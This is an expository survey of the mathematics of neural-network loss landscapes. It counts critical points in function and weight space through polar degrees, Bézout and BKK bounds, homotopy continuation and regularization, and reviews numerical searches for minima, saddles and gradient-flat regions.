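An example is the sphere x² + y² + z² = 1 with the loss 4(x − u)² + (y − v)², which does not depend on z. The kernel K is the vertical direction, so k and the codimension are both 1. Projecting along K maps the sphere onto the unit disc in the horizontal plane. Each point inside the disc is the image of two points on the sphere. These two points merge at the equator, where the tangent plane is vertical. The equator is the ramification locus, and its image, the unit circle, is the branch locus. For other varieties, the ramification locus consists of the points where the tangent space shares more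 directions with K than it does at most points, together with the limits of such points.

The loss is zero at the two points directly above and below (u, v). The other critical points are on the equator. A small vertical step from the equator does not change the loss to first order, so a point there is critical if it is critical along the equator. Finding these points is the earlier problem of the circle with weights 4 and 1, which has four solutions.

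For the target (0.3, 0.5), all six critical points are real, and the zero-loss points are at heights of about ±0.81. The bad local minimum on the circle has become a saddle, because a step off the equator moves the projected point inwards, closer to the target. For the target (1.5, 0.5), which is outside the disc, the zero-loss points have imaginary heights, so the global minimum is on the equator, near (0.99, 0.16, 0), and its loss is not zero.

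If the loss is (x − u)², the kernel has dimension 2. The zero-loss points form the circle x = u on the sphere. The ramification locus is the two points (±1, 0, 0), and both are critical.

### Leaving out polar degrees

For cones, Marchetti and colleagues count the critical points on the ramification locus by extending the formula of Draisma and colleagues, in which the polar degrees add up to the generic ED degree. List the polar degrees as δ₀, δ₁, δ₂ and so on, where δ₀ is the degree of the variety. If X has codimension c and k is at least c, the number of critical points on the ramification locus is

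δ_{k−c+1} + δ_{k−c+2} + …

Each extra dimension of the kernel removes one more term from the start of the sum. When k = c, the sum is missing only δ₀, but there are exactly δ₀ zero-loss points, so the total is still the generic ED degree. The proof assumes that the cone is smooth except at its tip and that its tangent hyperplanes form a hypersurface in the space of all hyperplanes.

The neuron that computes (t₁x₁ + t₂x₂)³ satisfies both assumptions. Its functions form a cone of codimension 2 with polar degrees 3 and 4. Squared error does not always agree with the theorem, because its quadratic form is not generic:

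| Examples | k | Generic form | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0 | 7 points | 7 points |
| 3 | 1 | 7 points | 7 points |
| 2 | 2 | 3 with zero loss, 4 others | 3 with zero loss, 2 others |
| 1 | 3 | a curve | two curves |

With the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared error is

(t₁³ − y₁)² + (t₂³ − y₂)².

Its derivatives are 6t₁²(t₁³ − y₁) and 6t₂²(t₂³ − y₂). Three complex functions fit both examples. Two more fit one example and output zero on the other, and each of these two counts twice because t₁ and t₂ appear squared in the derivatives. With only the first example, the functions with t₁ = 0 form a second critical curve, on which the loss is y₁². Descent can end on this curve, for example if y₁ is positive and t₁ starts negative.

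### Attention with one or two examples

The small attention layer has a function space of codimension 1 in a six-dimensional space. Each training example consists of two tokens and their two desired outputs, so it lowers the kernel's dimension by 2. Marchetti and colleagues computed the critical sets by computer algebra:

| k | Generic form | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 points | 14 points (three or more examples) |
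| 1 | 14 points | cannot occur |
| 2 | 4 points and a curve | a curve and two lines (two examples) |
| 3 | a surface | cannot occur |
| 4 | a three-dimensional set | a three-dimensional set (one example) |
| 5 | a four-dimensional set | cannot occur |

The polar degrees are 4, 6 and 4. When k = 1, 4 of the 14 points have zero loss and the other 10 (6 + 4) are on the ramification locus. When k = 2, only the 4 from the last polar degree remain, and when k ≥ 3, none remain. The formula gives the right numbers here even though the variety does not satisfy the formula's assumptions.

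Under squared error, two lines replace the last four points. To see why, recall that the layer's output is VMMᵀAM, where the columns of M are the tokens. If M is invertible, the loss on an example depends on the weights only through the row vector VMMᵀA. Two examples, with token matrices M₁ and M₂, give two of these vectors. For most V, we can choose A to produce any pair of vectors, and so to fit both examples. These solutions form the zero-loss curve as V varies.

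For two exceptional directions of V, however, VM₁M₁ᵀ is a multiple of VM₂M₂ᵀ. One of the layer's two vectors is then a fixed multiple of the other, and the layer cannot fit both examples unless their outputs happen to match. The best possible fit puts two linear conditions on the four entries of A. A third condition, that a small change in V doesn't reduce the loss, leaves one line for each direction. Both lines are real for real data because M₁M₁ᵀ and M₂M₂ᵀ are positive definite. The loss is constant along each line and generally not zero.

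### One variety, two networks

The 2 × 3 matrices of rank at most 1 are the function space of a linear network with three inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs. They also form the singular locus of the attention hypersurface, where the layer's two quadratic polynomials are proportional. Marchetti and colleagues studied both cases. The table includes their results for a generic form with the same kernel dimension:

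| Examples | k | Generic form | Linear network | Singular attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0 | 10 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 2 | 10 points, 3 with zero loss | 2 lines | 6 lines |
| 1 | 4 | a surface | 2 planes | 2 planes |

The Eckart–Young theorem gives the linear network's two critical points. With two examples, one direction of the input space never occurs in the data, so the hidden neuron's weight in that direction doesn't affect the loss, and each point becomes a line. With one example, the critical points form two planes. On one plane, the network fits the example exactly. On the other, it outputs zero for the training input, and any nonzero output for other inputs is perpendicular to the desired output.

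A singular attention layer multiplies a·z by the sum of q(u) over both tokens u, where z is the token whose output it computes, a is a vector and q is a quadratic polynomial. With two examples, q affects the loss only through the two values of this sum, p₁ and p₂, so the loss depends on a 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1 with rows p₁a and p₂a. Since q has three coefficients, one degree of freedom remains, so each critical matrix gives a line of critical points. The linear network also reduces to a 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1, but its data weight both rows in the same way, while in the attention layer each example weights its own row according to its tokens. The loss on such matrices has two critical points with equal weights and six with generic ones, which is why the linear network has two critical lines and the attention layer has six. The shape of the function space and the number of examples are therefore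 not enough to determine the critical set.

### Pieces, degrees and dimensions

An infinite critical set can still have a finite number of connected pieces. Marchetti and colleagues found all the pieces for linear networks of any size. Consider a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and a narrowest layer of three neurons. With plentiful data, it has 120 isolated critical functions of rank 3. With five generic examples, the functions of rank 3 form 26 critical pieces:

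| Rank on the training inputs | Pieces | Dimension of each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 | 5 | 21 |
| 0 | 1 | 21 |

On the span of the training inputs, each piece keeps up to three of the target's five singular terms. Any remaining rank acts only on input directions absent from the data. The loss is constant on each piece, and only the piece that keeps the three largest terms consists of local minima. The other pieces are made up of saddles, even though many of them have a higher dimension than the piece of minima.

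Degree measures how curved a critical set is and applies to any set defined by polynomial equations. For a generic form, the zero-loss set is a general linear slice of X, so it has the same degree as X. The attention layer's zero-loss curve therefore has degree 4 when k = 2. For squared error with two examples, the curve is a hyperbola, which has degree 2.

For networks with other smooth activation functions, dimension is often the only one of these measures available. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considered such networks with P weights and biases, m outputs and s examples, where P is larger than ms. The zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth manifold of dimension P − ms, though the desired outputs may first need an arbitrarily small change. Each output of each example gives one equation, and for almost all desired outputs these equations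 are independent at every solution. In the two-weight network, the equation ab = 1 gives a hyperbola. If the desired output is 0, the equation ab = 0 gives two crossing lines, which are not smooth at the origin, but any small change in the desired output turns them into a hyperbola.

The same subtraction works in function space. The attention layer's functions form a five-dimensional set, and two examples impose four conditions, so the functions that meet these conditions form a curve. The layer has six weights, so the weight settings that meet them form a surface. The extra dimension arises because one can rescale V and A without changing the function.

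Cooper also proved that the zero-loss set is not empty if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples and the activation is a smoothed ReLU. For example, a network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 21,401 weights and biases. With 50 generic examples, its global minima form a manifold of dimension 21,351. At each of these minima, the Hessian has 50 positive eigenvalues and 21,351 zero eigenvalues.

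Bad critical points, like good ones, can form sets of high dimension. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* describes families of critical points at which the network outputs the mean of the desired outputs, whatever the input. In one family, the first and last weight matrices and all the hidden biases are zero, while the weights between hidden layers are free. For the network with 21,401 parameters, this family has dimension 20,000.

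The same work shows that a network has no isolated local minima if every hidden layer has more neurons than there are examples. One can then change the output weights without affecting the outputs on the training data, so every local minimum has others arbitrarily close to it. It is unknown what dimension the whole critical set has, or whether such wide networks can have isolated saddles.

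## How many critical points are there in the space of weights?

In weight space, critical points usually form curves and surfaces even when data are plentiful. There are three ways to get a finite number: count the connected pieces, add a penalty that breaks them into isolated points, or divide the pieces into flat parts and count the parts.

### One function, many weights

Exchanging two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, does not change the network's function. A layer of k neurons therefore has k! equivalent orderings. If the activation function is tanh, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Together, these symmetries give up to 2^k · k! copies of each critical point, or 8 for two neurons and 3,840 for five.

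Other symmetries are continuous. For example, the rescaling that leaves ab unchanged in the two-weight network also works for a ReLU neuron, as long as the factor is positive. Linear networks have even more freedom, because any invertible matrix A can go between two layers:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁).

Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Loss Surface Of Deep Linear Networks* that these changes turn critical points into other critical points. The only critical point of a linear network that can be isolated is therefore the one where all the weights are zero.

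For the two-weight network, the minima, where ab = 1, form two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Trager and colleagues generalize this to linear networks of any size. Let r be the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input and output layers, and let b be the number of hidden layers with r neurons. For every matrix W of rank r, the weights whose product is W form 2^b connected pieces. If the rank of W is less than r, they form a single piece.

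The number 2^b comes from b signs that cannot change. If a hidden layer has r neurons, the product of all the matrices up to that layer is AR, where R is a fixed matrix and A is an invertible r × r matrix that depends on the weights. The determinant of A cannot change sign without passing through zero, and at zero the network would no longer compute W. For the equation xyz = 1, b is 2, and the four pieces are the four ways to choose the signs of x, y and z so that their product is positive. A network with ten inputs, ten outputs and 20 hidden layers of five neurons has 2²⁰ pieces, or more than a million, for each critical function of rank 5. With complex weights there is always one piece, because the determinant can go around zero.

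Adding one hidden neuron can remove the barrier. With two hidden neurons, one input and one output, the minima satisfy a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1 and form one connected piece. Without leaving this set, the weights can change gradually until the second neuron computes the whole function. The first neuron's weights can then change sign, and the first neuron can gradually become the one that computes the function again.

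### A penalty that isolates critical points

Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights to the loss, which is called regularization. For the two-weight network, this gives

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)² + t(a² + b²), with t between 0 and 1.

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

b(ab − 1) + ta = 0 and a(ab − 1) + tb = 0.

If we multiply the first equation by a and the second by b, and subtract, we find that a² = b². There are five solutions:

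| Critical point | Number | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0 | 1 | saddle |
| a = b = ±√(1 − t) | 2 | global minima |
| a = −b = ±i√(1 + t) | 2 | not real |

For t = 0.1, the minima are near (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95), one close to each branch of the hyperbola, and their loss is 0.19. As t tends to zero, the four nonzero solutions approach the complex curve ab = 1. When t reaches 1, the two minima merge with the saddle, and for larger t the origin is the only real critical point and the global minimum.

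The same penalty on every weight does not always isolate the critical points. If a linear network has two neurons in a hidden layer, using a rotation matrix for A changes neither the function nor the sum of the squared weights. Mehta and colleagues give an example in which a curve of minima remains even with the penalty. They therefore multiply each weight by its own random coefficient before squaring it. They prove that for almost all coefficients, every real critical point with no zero weights is isolated and nondegenerate, and they extend this to critical points with any given pattern of zero weights. The proof relies on each equation having its own penalty term. If the weight in that term is not zero, changing the term's coefficient shifts only that equation, so random coefficients almost never leave the equations degenerate.

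### Bézout and BKK bounds

Once the critical points are isolated, there are general upper bounds on their number. Both equations of the two-weight network have degree 3, so the bound from Bézout's theorem is 3 × 3 = 9. Four of the nine solutions are missing because they are at infinity.

The Bernshtein–Kushnirenko–Khovanskii bound, or BKK bound, also takes into account which terms the equations contain. In one variable, for example, x⁵ − x³ has degree 5 but only two nonzero roots, because its exponents span an interval of length 2. In two variables, each term is a point in the plane whose coordinates are its exponents, and the points of each equation span a polygon. The number of isolated solutions with both coordinates nonzero is at most the mixed area of the two polygons P and Q,

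area(P + Q) − area(P) − area(Q),

where P + Q is the set of all sums of a point in P and a point in Q.

The first equation of the two-weight network has the terms ab², b and a, so P is the triangle with corners (1, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The second equation gives a triangle Q with corners (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both triangles have area 1 and their sum has area 6, so there are at most 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 solutions with a and b nonzero. Adding the origin gives a bound of 5, which is the exact number of critical points. For more variables, polytopes and mixed volumes replace polygons and mixed areas.

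### Following solution paths

Homotopy continuation, which Graziani used for networks with squaring neurons, finds the solutions themselves. The simple system it starts from must have as many solutions as the bound allows. For the two-weight network and the Bézout bound, this could be a³ = 1 and b³ = 1, which has nine complex solutions. If f is the system to be solved and g is the simple one, the solver follows the solutions of

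(1 − s)f + γsg = 0

as s decreases from 1 to 0. At each step, it predicts where a solution will move and then corrects the prediction with Newton's method. Here, five of the paths end at the critical points and four go to infinity.

γ is a complex constant chosen at random so that, with probability 1, no two paths meet before s reaches 0. This holds for the same reason that generic complex targets all have the same number of critical points. Every isolated solution is at the end of some path, so a solver that follows every path finds all the isolated solutions. A smaller upper bound saves work because fewer paths go to infinity.

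### Counts for small linear networks

If a linear network has H hidden layers and N weights, each of the N equations has degree 2H + 1, so the Bézout bound is (2H + 1)^N. Mehta and colleagues compared this with the actual number of critical points for several small architectures, and Bharadwaj and Hoşten (2023), in *Complex Critical Points of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, extended the calculations to many more. Both groups drew the data from a standard normal distribution and the penalty coefficients from a uniform distribution. Mehta and colleagues solved 1,000 random problems for each case, and Bharadwaj and Hoşten solved 100. The table combines some of their results, with the largest number of real critical points that either group reported:

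| Layer widths | Examples | Weights | Bézout bound | BKK bound | Complex | Most real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 8 | 6,561 | 1,089 | 33 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 8 | 6,561 | 1,089 | 225 | 29 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 2 | 12 | 531,441 | 60,025 | 705 | 29 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 12 | 531,441 | 60,025 | 2,537 | 73 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 389,017 | 8,825 | 101 |
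| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 125 | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 12 | 244,140,625 | 780,801 | 641 | 65 |

The BKK bound is exact for the smallest networks but soon becomes far too high as they grow. It depends only on which terms appear in the equations, not on their coefficients, which are closely related to one another. The bound also does not change with the number of examples, whereas the actual count grows until there are as many examples as inputs. With layer widths 2, 2 and 2, the count is 225 whenever there are at least 2 examples.

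These numbers are much higher than the counts in function space. With plentiful data, the network with widths 2, 2 and 2 has only four critical functions, including those of lower rank, but its penalized loss can have 29 real critical points. Sign changes account for part of the difference. Random penalty coefficients remove the permutation symmetry, but flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden neuron still leaves the penalized loss unchanged, so every critical point with two active neurons comes in four versions.

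For one hidden layer of d neurons, p outputs and a single example, Bharadwaj and Hoşten prove a bound of (1 + 4p)^d on the number of critical points, whatever the number of inputs. With one example, the equations fix the ratios between the weights into each neuron, so each neuron has only one unknown input weight. Eliminating the output weights then leaves d equations of degree 4p, which have at most (4p)^d solutions with every neuron active. Adding the cases in which some neurons have only zero weights gives (1 + 4p)^d.

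This bound is exact for one hidden neuron in all the cases that they computed, but for two neurons and two outputs it is 81, compared with an actual count of 33. All the one-example counts that the two groups report for a single hidden layer fit a sharper formula, the sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of

(d choose k) · (p choose k) · 4^k.

Here k is the number of active neurons. For d = p = 2, the sum is 1 + 16 + 16 = 33. The terms with k greater than p are zero because with more active neurons than outputs, there are too many equations to satisfy. Finding a similar reduction for two or more examples is still an open problem.

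### Bad minima that the penalty creates

Without a penalty, linear networks trained with squared error have no bad local minima. Mehta and colleagues found that a penalty can create them. One problem with three inputs, two hidden neurons, three outputs and five examples had four global minima with a loss of 7.137 and four bad local minima at 7.168, only 0.4% higher. The four minima in each group are sign-reversed copies of one another. In 13,000 random problems with one hidden layer and a single example, every local minimum was global.

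One way a penalty can create bad minima is easiest to see when the penalty is weak. Without the penalty, all the weights in a connected set of global minima have the same loss. If the penalty has several local minima along the set, with different values, the lowest becomes the global minimum of the penalized loss and the others become bad minima.

In deeper networks, even the same penalty on every weight creates a bad minimum. Take the network with three weights and the loss

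½(xyz − 1)² + (t/2)(x² + y² + z²).

For any positive t, the penalty makes the loss curve upward in every direction at the origin, so the non-strict saddle there becomes a local minimum. For t = 0.1, the nine real critical points are:

| Critical points | Number | Loss | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z = ±0.96, with xyz positive | 4 | 0.145 | global minima |
| x = y = z = 0 | 1 | 0.500 | bad local minimum |
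| x, y, z = ±0.10, with xyz positive | 4 | 0.5005 | saddles |

The bad minimum is very shallow, since the loss rises by only 0.0005 from there to the nearest saddle. A penalty can therefore remove a non-strict saddle but create a shallow bad minimum. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) shows that, under suitable conditions, every critical point of a penalized product of matrices is either a local minimum or a strict saddle.

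Mehta and colleagues found that the average number of real critical points falls as the penalty gets stronger, that is, as the range of its coefficients increases. Similarly, the two-weight network goes from three critical points to one when t passes 1.

### The XOR problem

The equations of a tanh network are not polynomial, so researchers can't use Bézout's theorem to tell how many solutions to look for. They can still follow paths of solutions. In *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, Coetzee and Stonick (1996) did this for the classic XOR problem, in which a network must classify its two inputs as having the same sign or opposite signs. Their network had two hidden tanh neurons and a tanh output, and they added a small penalty on the weights.

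Their method gradually deforms a simple bowl-shaped loss into the network's loss and follows the bowl's critical point as the loss changes. A single path may pass through several critical points of the final loss and then go to infinity, so they added a second deformation that moves from one path to another. From 250 starting points, they found 17 minima and 44 saddles, none of them copies of one another. Each of these 61 critical points comes in up to eight copies, which gives as many as 488 critical points, including up to 136 minima. The total may be slightly lower because some critical points have fewer copies. For example, the critical point where all the weights are zero occurs only once.

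The list may be incomplete, although an ordinary descent method that can find only minima also found 17. Only four of the 17 minima classify all four input patterns correctly, and the other 13 misclassify two. For this task, the minima depend heavily on the architecture. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, studied a network with one hidden neuron and direct connections from the inputs to the output, and proved that all its minima have zero error and all its other critical points are saddles.

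Coetzee and Stonick also tried a harder classification problem with 45 data points and five hidden neurons. They found 1,722 critical points that were not copies of one another, of which 28 were minima. With up to 3,840 copies each, these represent about 6.6 million critical points. They stopped the search after several weeks of computing, while it was still finding new saddles.

### Critical points inherited from narrower networks

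Large networks are far too big for such searches, but some of their critical points come from those of smaller networks. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, counted these for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. Suppose a narrower network is at a critical point. If we copy one of its neurons and divide the outgoing weights between the original and the copy in any proportion, the function does not change. The derivatives of the loss for each of the two neurons are equal or proportional to those for the single neuron before the split, so they are all zero and the wider network is also at a critical point. Varying the proportions gives an affine subspace, or flat set, of critical points.

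To get from r neurons to m, each of the m neurons must be a copy of one of the r originals, and every original needs at least one copy. The number of ways to do this is

G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) · (r choose i) · i^m, summed over i = 1, …, r.

Each critical point of the narrower network produces this many subspaces, if we treat reorderings of its neurons as the same critical point.

Global minima have more freedom. Let r* be the smallest width that can reach zero loss, and assume that the solution at that width is unique apart from the order of the neurons. A wider network can then also have idle neurons, whose outputs cancel or have weight zero. At a critical point with nonzero loss, an idle neuron with arbitrary input weights would usually offer a way to reduce the error, but when the loss is already zero there is nothing to reduce. The number of subspaces of global minima is therefore

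T(r*, m) = Σ (m choose u) · G(r*, m − u) · B(u), summed over u = 0, …, m − r*.

Here u is the number of idle neurons, and B(u) is the number of ways to divide them into groups whose output weights add up to zero. The values of B(0) through B(4) are 1, 1, 2, 5 and 15.

For example, let r* be 10, and suppose that each narrower width from 1 to 9 has just one critical point apart from reorderings. The formulas then give:

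| Width m | Inherited critical subspaces | Subspaces of global minima | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.38 billion | 240 million | 5.8 |
| 12 | 18.8 billion | 9.06 billion | 2.1 |
| 13 | 244 billion | 259 billion | 0.94 |
| 20 | 5.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.017 |

With one neuron more than necessary, critical subspaces with nonzero loss outnumber subspaces of global minima by almost six to one. At twice the necessary width, subspaces of global minima outnumber the others by 57 to one. Şimşek and colleagues prove that global minima still outnumber the others at large widths even if the narrower networks have more critical points, up to "9 choose k − 1" at width 10 − k in this example. With several hidden layers, the numbers for each layer multiply, so adding layers increases whichever majority there is.

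The ratio compares numbers of subspaces and doesn't measure how much of weight space leads to them. It also depends on what we count. At width 10 there are 10! separate global minima, but at any greater width all the subspaces of global minima join into one connected piece. This is possible because an idle neuron can become a copy of another neuron and take over its output weights, leaving the other neuron idle. Repeating this can put the neurons in any order.

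The count also does not show how many of the inherited points are saddles. Copies of a strict saddle are always strict saddles, but copying a neuron at a local minimum can produce both local minima and strict saddles. Wide networks may also have critical points that do not come from narrower networks.

### Bounds for other activation functions

Upper bounds similar to Bézout's exist for tanh and sigmoid networks of any size. They rely on the derivative of tanh being a polynomial in tanh, 1 − tanh². Functions built from chains of such relations are called Pfaffian, and a theorem of Askold Khovanskii limits how many solutions their equations can have. In *A Topological Description of Loss Surfaces Based on Betti Numbers*, Bucarelli, D'Inverno and colleagues (2024) apply related results to the set of weights whose loss is at most c. The Betti numbers of this set count its connected pieces and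 its holes of each dimension. For instance, if the loss has exactly k global minima, all isolated, the set has k pieces when c is just above the minimum.

Bucarelli and colleagues bound the sum of the Betti numbers. With one hidden layer of h neurons, the bound grows like O(h)^O(h), and with a fixed number of hidden layers greater than one, it grows like O(h²)^O(h²). The number of weights grows in proportion to h in the first case and h² in the second. For a fixed network, the bound is exponential in m², where m is the number of training examples.

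They describe the bounds as qualitative, and the XOR network shows how loose the bounds are. One factor of the bound is 2^(ℓ(ℓ−1)/2), where ℓ is the number of tanh values that the network computes over the whole training set. The XOR network has three tanh neurons and four training examples, so ℓ is 12 and this factor alone is about 7 × 10¹⁹, whereas Coetzee and Stonick found at most 136 minima. Adding a penalty of any strength also leaves the bound unchanged, even though a strong penalty can leave only one minimum.

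## What do searches for minima and saddles in neural networks find?

Complete lists of critical points exist only for very small networks. For larger ones, researchers start a search from many different weights and study the points where it ends. The points they find depend on the search method and the starting weights as well as on the loss.

### How the searches work

The simplest search is to train the network many times from random starting weights. Gradient descent almost never ends at a strict saddle, so this search finds mainly minima. It finds each minimum only as often as the random starts lead there, so it will usually miss a minimum that one start in a million reaches.

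Newton's method can find saddles too. If the gradient at the current weights is g and the Hessian is H, the gradient after a small step p is about g + Hp. Newton's method makes this zero by solving Hp = −g. Suppose the weights differ from a nearby critical point by vᵢ in a direction with curvature λᵢ. The gradient in that direction is about λᵢvᵢ. Newton's method divides the negative gradient by λᵢ, so the step is about −vᵢ, which leads to the critical point whatever the sign of λᵢ. Saddles and maxima therefore attract the method just as minima do. Researchers usually start it from weights saved during training, which favours critical points near the training path.

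Another method minimizes ½‖∇L‖², half the squared length of the gradient, which is zero at critical points of every kind. Chemists have used it since the 1970s. The points it finds depend on the starting points in the same way, and it can also get stuck at points that are not critical.

Two more methods come from chemistry, where they are applied to the energy of a molecule instead of a loss. Basin-hopping changes the weights at random, descends to the nearest minimum, and accepts or rejects the new minimum depending on how the loss has changed. It favours low minima that it can reach in a few hops. A transition-state search starts from two known minima and lays a chain of points between them. It moves the chain onto a path of low loss, then refines the highest points on the path into saddles of index 1, called transition states. It therefore misses saddles of higher index, and any saddle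 that leads only to undiscovered minima.

### Index against training error

In 2014, Dauphin and colleagues used Newton's method to test a prediction from the theory of random functions, that critical points with higher loss have a higher index. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They then ran 200 searches for critical points, half starting from random weights and half from weights from one of 20 training runs, with a little noise added. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they trained 100 deeper networks and searched for a critical point near each network's weights.

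In both cases the points lay along a curve that rose from low index at low error to high index at high error. A local minimum with high error would have been far from this curve. The Hessians also had many eigenvalues close to zero, which Dauphin and colleagues took as a sign of plateaus around the critical points. They did not report how small the gradient had to be for a point to count as critical.

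### A test with known critical points

In *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019) tested such searches on a linear autoencoder whose critical points are all known. The network had 16 inputs and four hidden neurons. Each critical function keeps up to four of the data's 16 principal components, so there are 2,517 such functions. One is the global minimum and the rest are saddles. Frye and colleagues ran 150 searches with each of three methods, starting from points along ten training runs.

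Two versions of Newton's method found points with the losses and indices of true critical points, as long as the squared length of the gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰. Minimizing the gradient directly worked much less well. Of those runs, 62.7% got stuck, and the successful ones took about a hundred times as many steps.

In a similar 2017 survey of nonlinear networks, Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri had accepted points with squared gradients below 10⁻⁶. At that cutoff, many points in the linear test had the wrong loss or index. The plot of index against loss still looked roughly right, but this was little reassurance, because Frye and colleagues got a similar rising curve from just the points where their searches began.

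Even the accurate searches gave a biased sample. A fair sample of the critical functions would include all 16 principal components equally often, but these samples favoured the components with the most variation, along with a few others that differed between training runs. Frye and colleagues measured the imbalance by the entropy of the distribution, which would be 4 bits for a fair sample:

| Starting points | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common components |
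|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over training steps | 2.22 bits | 4.7 |
| Spread evenly over loss levels | 3.05 bits | 8.3 |
| The same, with moderate noise added | 3.34 bits | 10.1 |

Spreading the starts over training steps probably did worst because most of those steps are close to the global minimum, which keeps only the four largest components. Adding more noise did not help and strengthened the bias towards large components. The samples were also small, since a method can find at most 6% of the 2,517 critical functions in 150 searches.

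### Gradient-flat regions

The same methods did much worse on nonlinear networks. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, explain why with a function of two variables. Its behaviour along one axis is enough to show the problem:

L(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x, with slope x³ − 6x + 9.

The only critical point of L is the minimum at x = −3. But the slope has a local minimum at x = √2, where it is about 3.34. A search that starts at x = 3 and tries to reduce the slope gets stuck there. Gradient descent on L would pass through this point and continue to −3.

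With many weights, the gradient of ½‖∇L‖² is H∇L, where H is the Hessian of L. This is zero at every critical point, but also wherever a nonzero gradient is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue zero. Frye and colleagues call these other points gradient-flat. A small step downhill from such a point lowers the loss but leaves the gradient almost unchanged. Newton's method fails there too, because no step p solves Hp = −∇L. The Hessians of neural networks usually have many eigenvalues near zero, so this can happen in many directions.

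Frye and colleagues trained an autoencoder with two nonlinear hidden layers on MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. They ran the better version of Newton's method 100 times, for 500 steps each. Only 14% of the runs ended at likely critical points, while 28% ended in gradient-flat regions and 58% at neither. 89% of the runs passed through a strongly gradient-flat point.

A small gradient is therefore weak evidence that a critical point is near. One run ended with a squared gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, smaller than any Frye and colleagues had seen while training the network, but almost all of this gradient lay in directions without curvature. Newton's method converges much faster once it is near an ordinary critical point. In the linear test it typically reduced the squared gradient to about 10⁻³⁰, and none of the nonlinear runs came close to that value.

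Frye and colleagues then plotted index against loss for the most gradient-flat point of each run, leaving out points with larger gradients. The points formed the same rising curve that the earlier surveys had reported, although most of them were not critical. The likely critical points did not follow the curve, as they had a low index but the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero. Since the data had mean zero, these points may belong to the families at which a network outputs the mean of the desired outputs, whatever the input.

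Frye and colleagues suspect that many of the points in the earlier surveys were also gradient-flat. The 2017 cutoff of 10⁻⁶ is in the middle of the range where most of Frye and colleagues' failed runs ended. Dauphin and colleagues gave no cutoff, but one of their training runs with a related method stopped at a gradient of about 1, only ten times smaller than during training. Some of the points may still have been close to real critical points, and this doesn't show that bad minima are common. But if points that are not critical also follow the rising curve, the curve can't be used as evidence that bad minima are rare.

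One of the new experiments did find a bad minimum. A network was trained on random labels for 50 images of zeros and ones, with a penalty on large weights. One search ended at a point of index 0 with a loss of ln 2, the loss of a classifier that gives both labels a probability of one half. The point where all weights are zero has the same index and loss. The penalty makes that point a minimum in this network, which has two hidden layers and no biases, just as it does in the three-weight network xyz.

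Homotopy continuation is not attracted to gradient-flat points, but it has trouble with singular Hessians. Adding a random penalty removes the singular Hessians, but it also changes the loss whose critical points we want to find.

### Minima and the passes between them

Chemists display the results of transition-state searches in a disconnectivity graph, a tree whose vertical axis is the energy or the loss. Each branch ends at the height of a minimum. Two branches join at the lowest height that a path between their minima must climb to. For the three-weight network with a penalty of strength 0.1, the tree has four long branches that end at a loss of 0.145 and one very short branch that ends at 0.5. All five join at 0.5005, so the bad minimum is visibly shallow.

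Transition states matter for training, even though gradient descent with small steps cannot climb over a barrier the way a heated molecule can. They lie on the borders between basins, and *Physics-Inspired Interpretability Of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that they may determine which basin the optimizer falls into.

In *Perspective: Energy Landscapes for Machine Learning*, Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017) found 89 minima and 121 transition states for a nonlinear regression model. They treated the minima as a network, linking two minima if a transition state connects them directly. In the networks of minima they studied, a few links were usually enough to get from any minimum to any other.

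In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) attempted a nearly complete search for minima and the saddles connecting them in networks trained on the XOR problem. The networks had one to six hidden tanh neurons and at most 32 weights and biases. The loss was cross-entropy plus a penalty on the square of every weight and bias, with penalty strengths from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹. They found the minima by basin-hopping and the saddles by transition-state searches.

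The numbers of minima and transition states rose rapidly with the number of hidden neurons, and the number of transition states per minimum also grew. But with three or more neurons and the weakest penalty, every minimum found fitted all four input patterns, except the one with all weights at zero. With one or two neurons, other minima also failed to fit all four patterns. Stronger penalties merged minima with transition states. With six neurons and a penalty of 10⁻², only two minima remained besides the one at zero.

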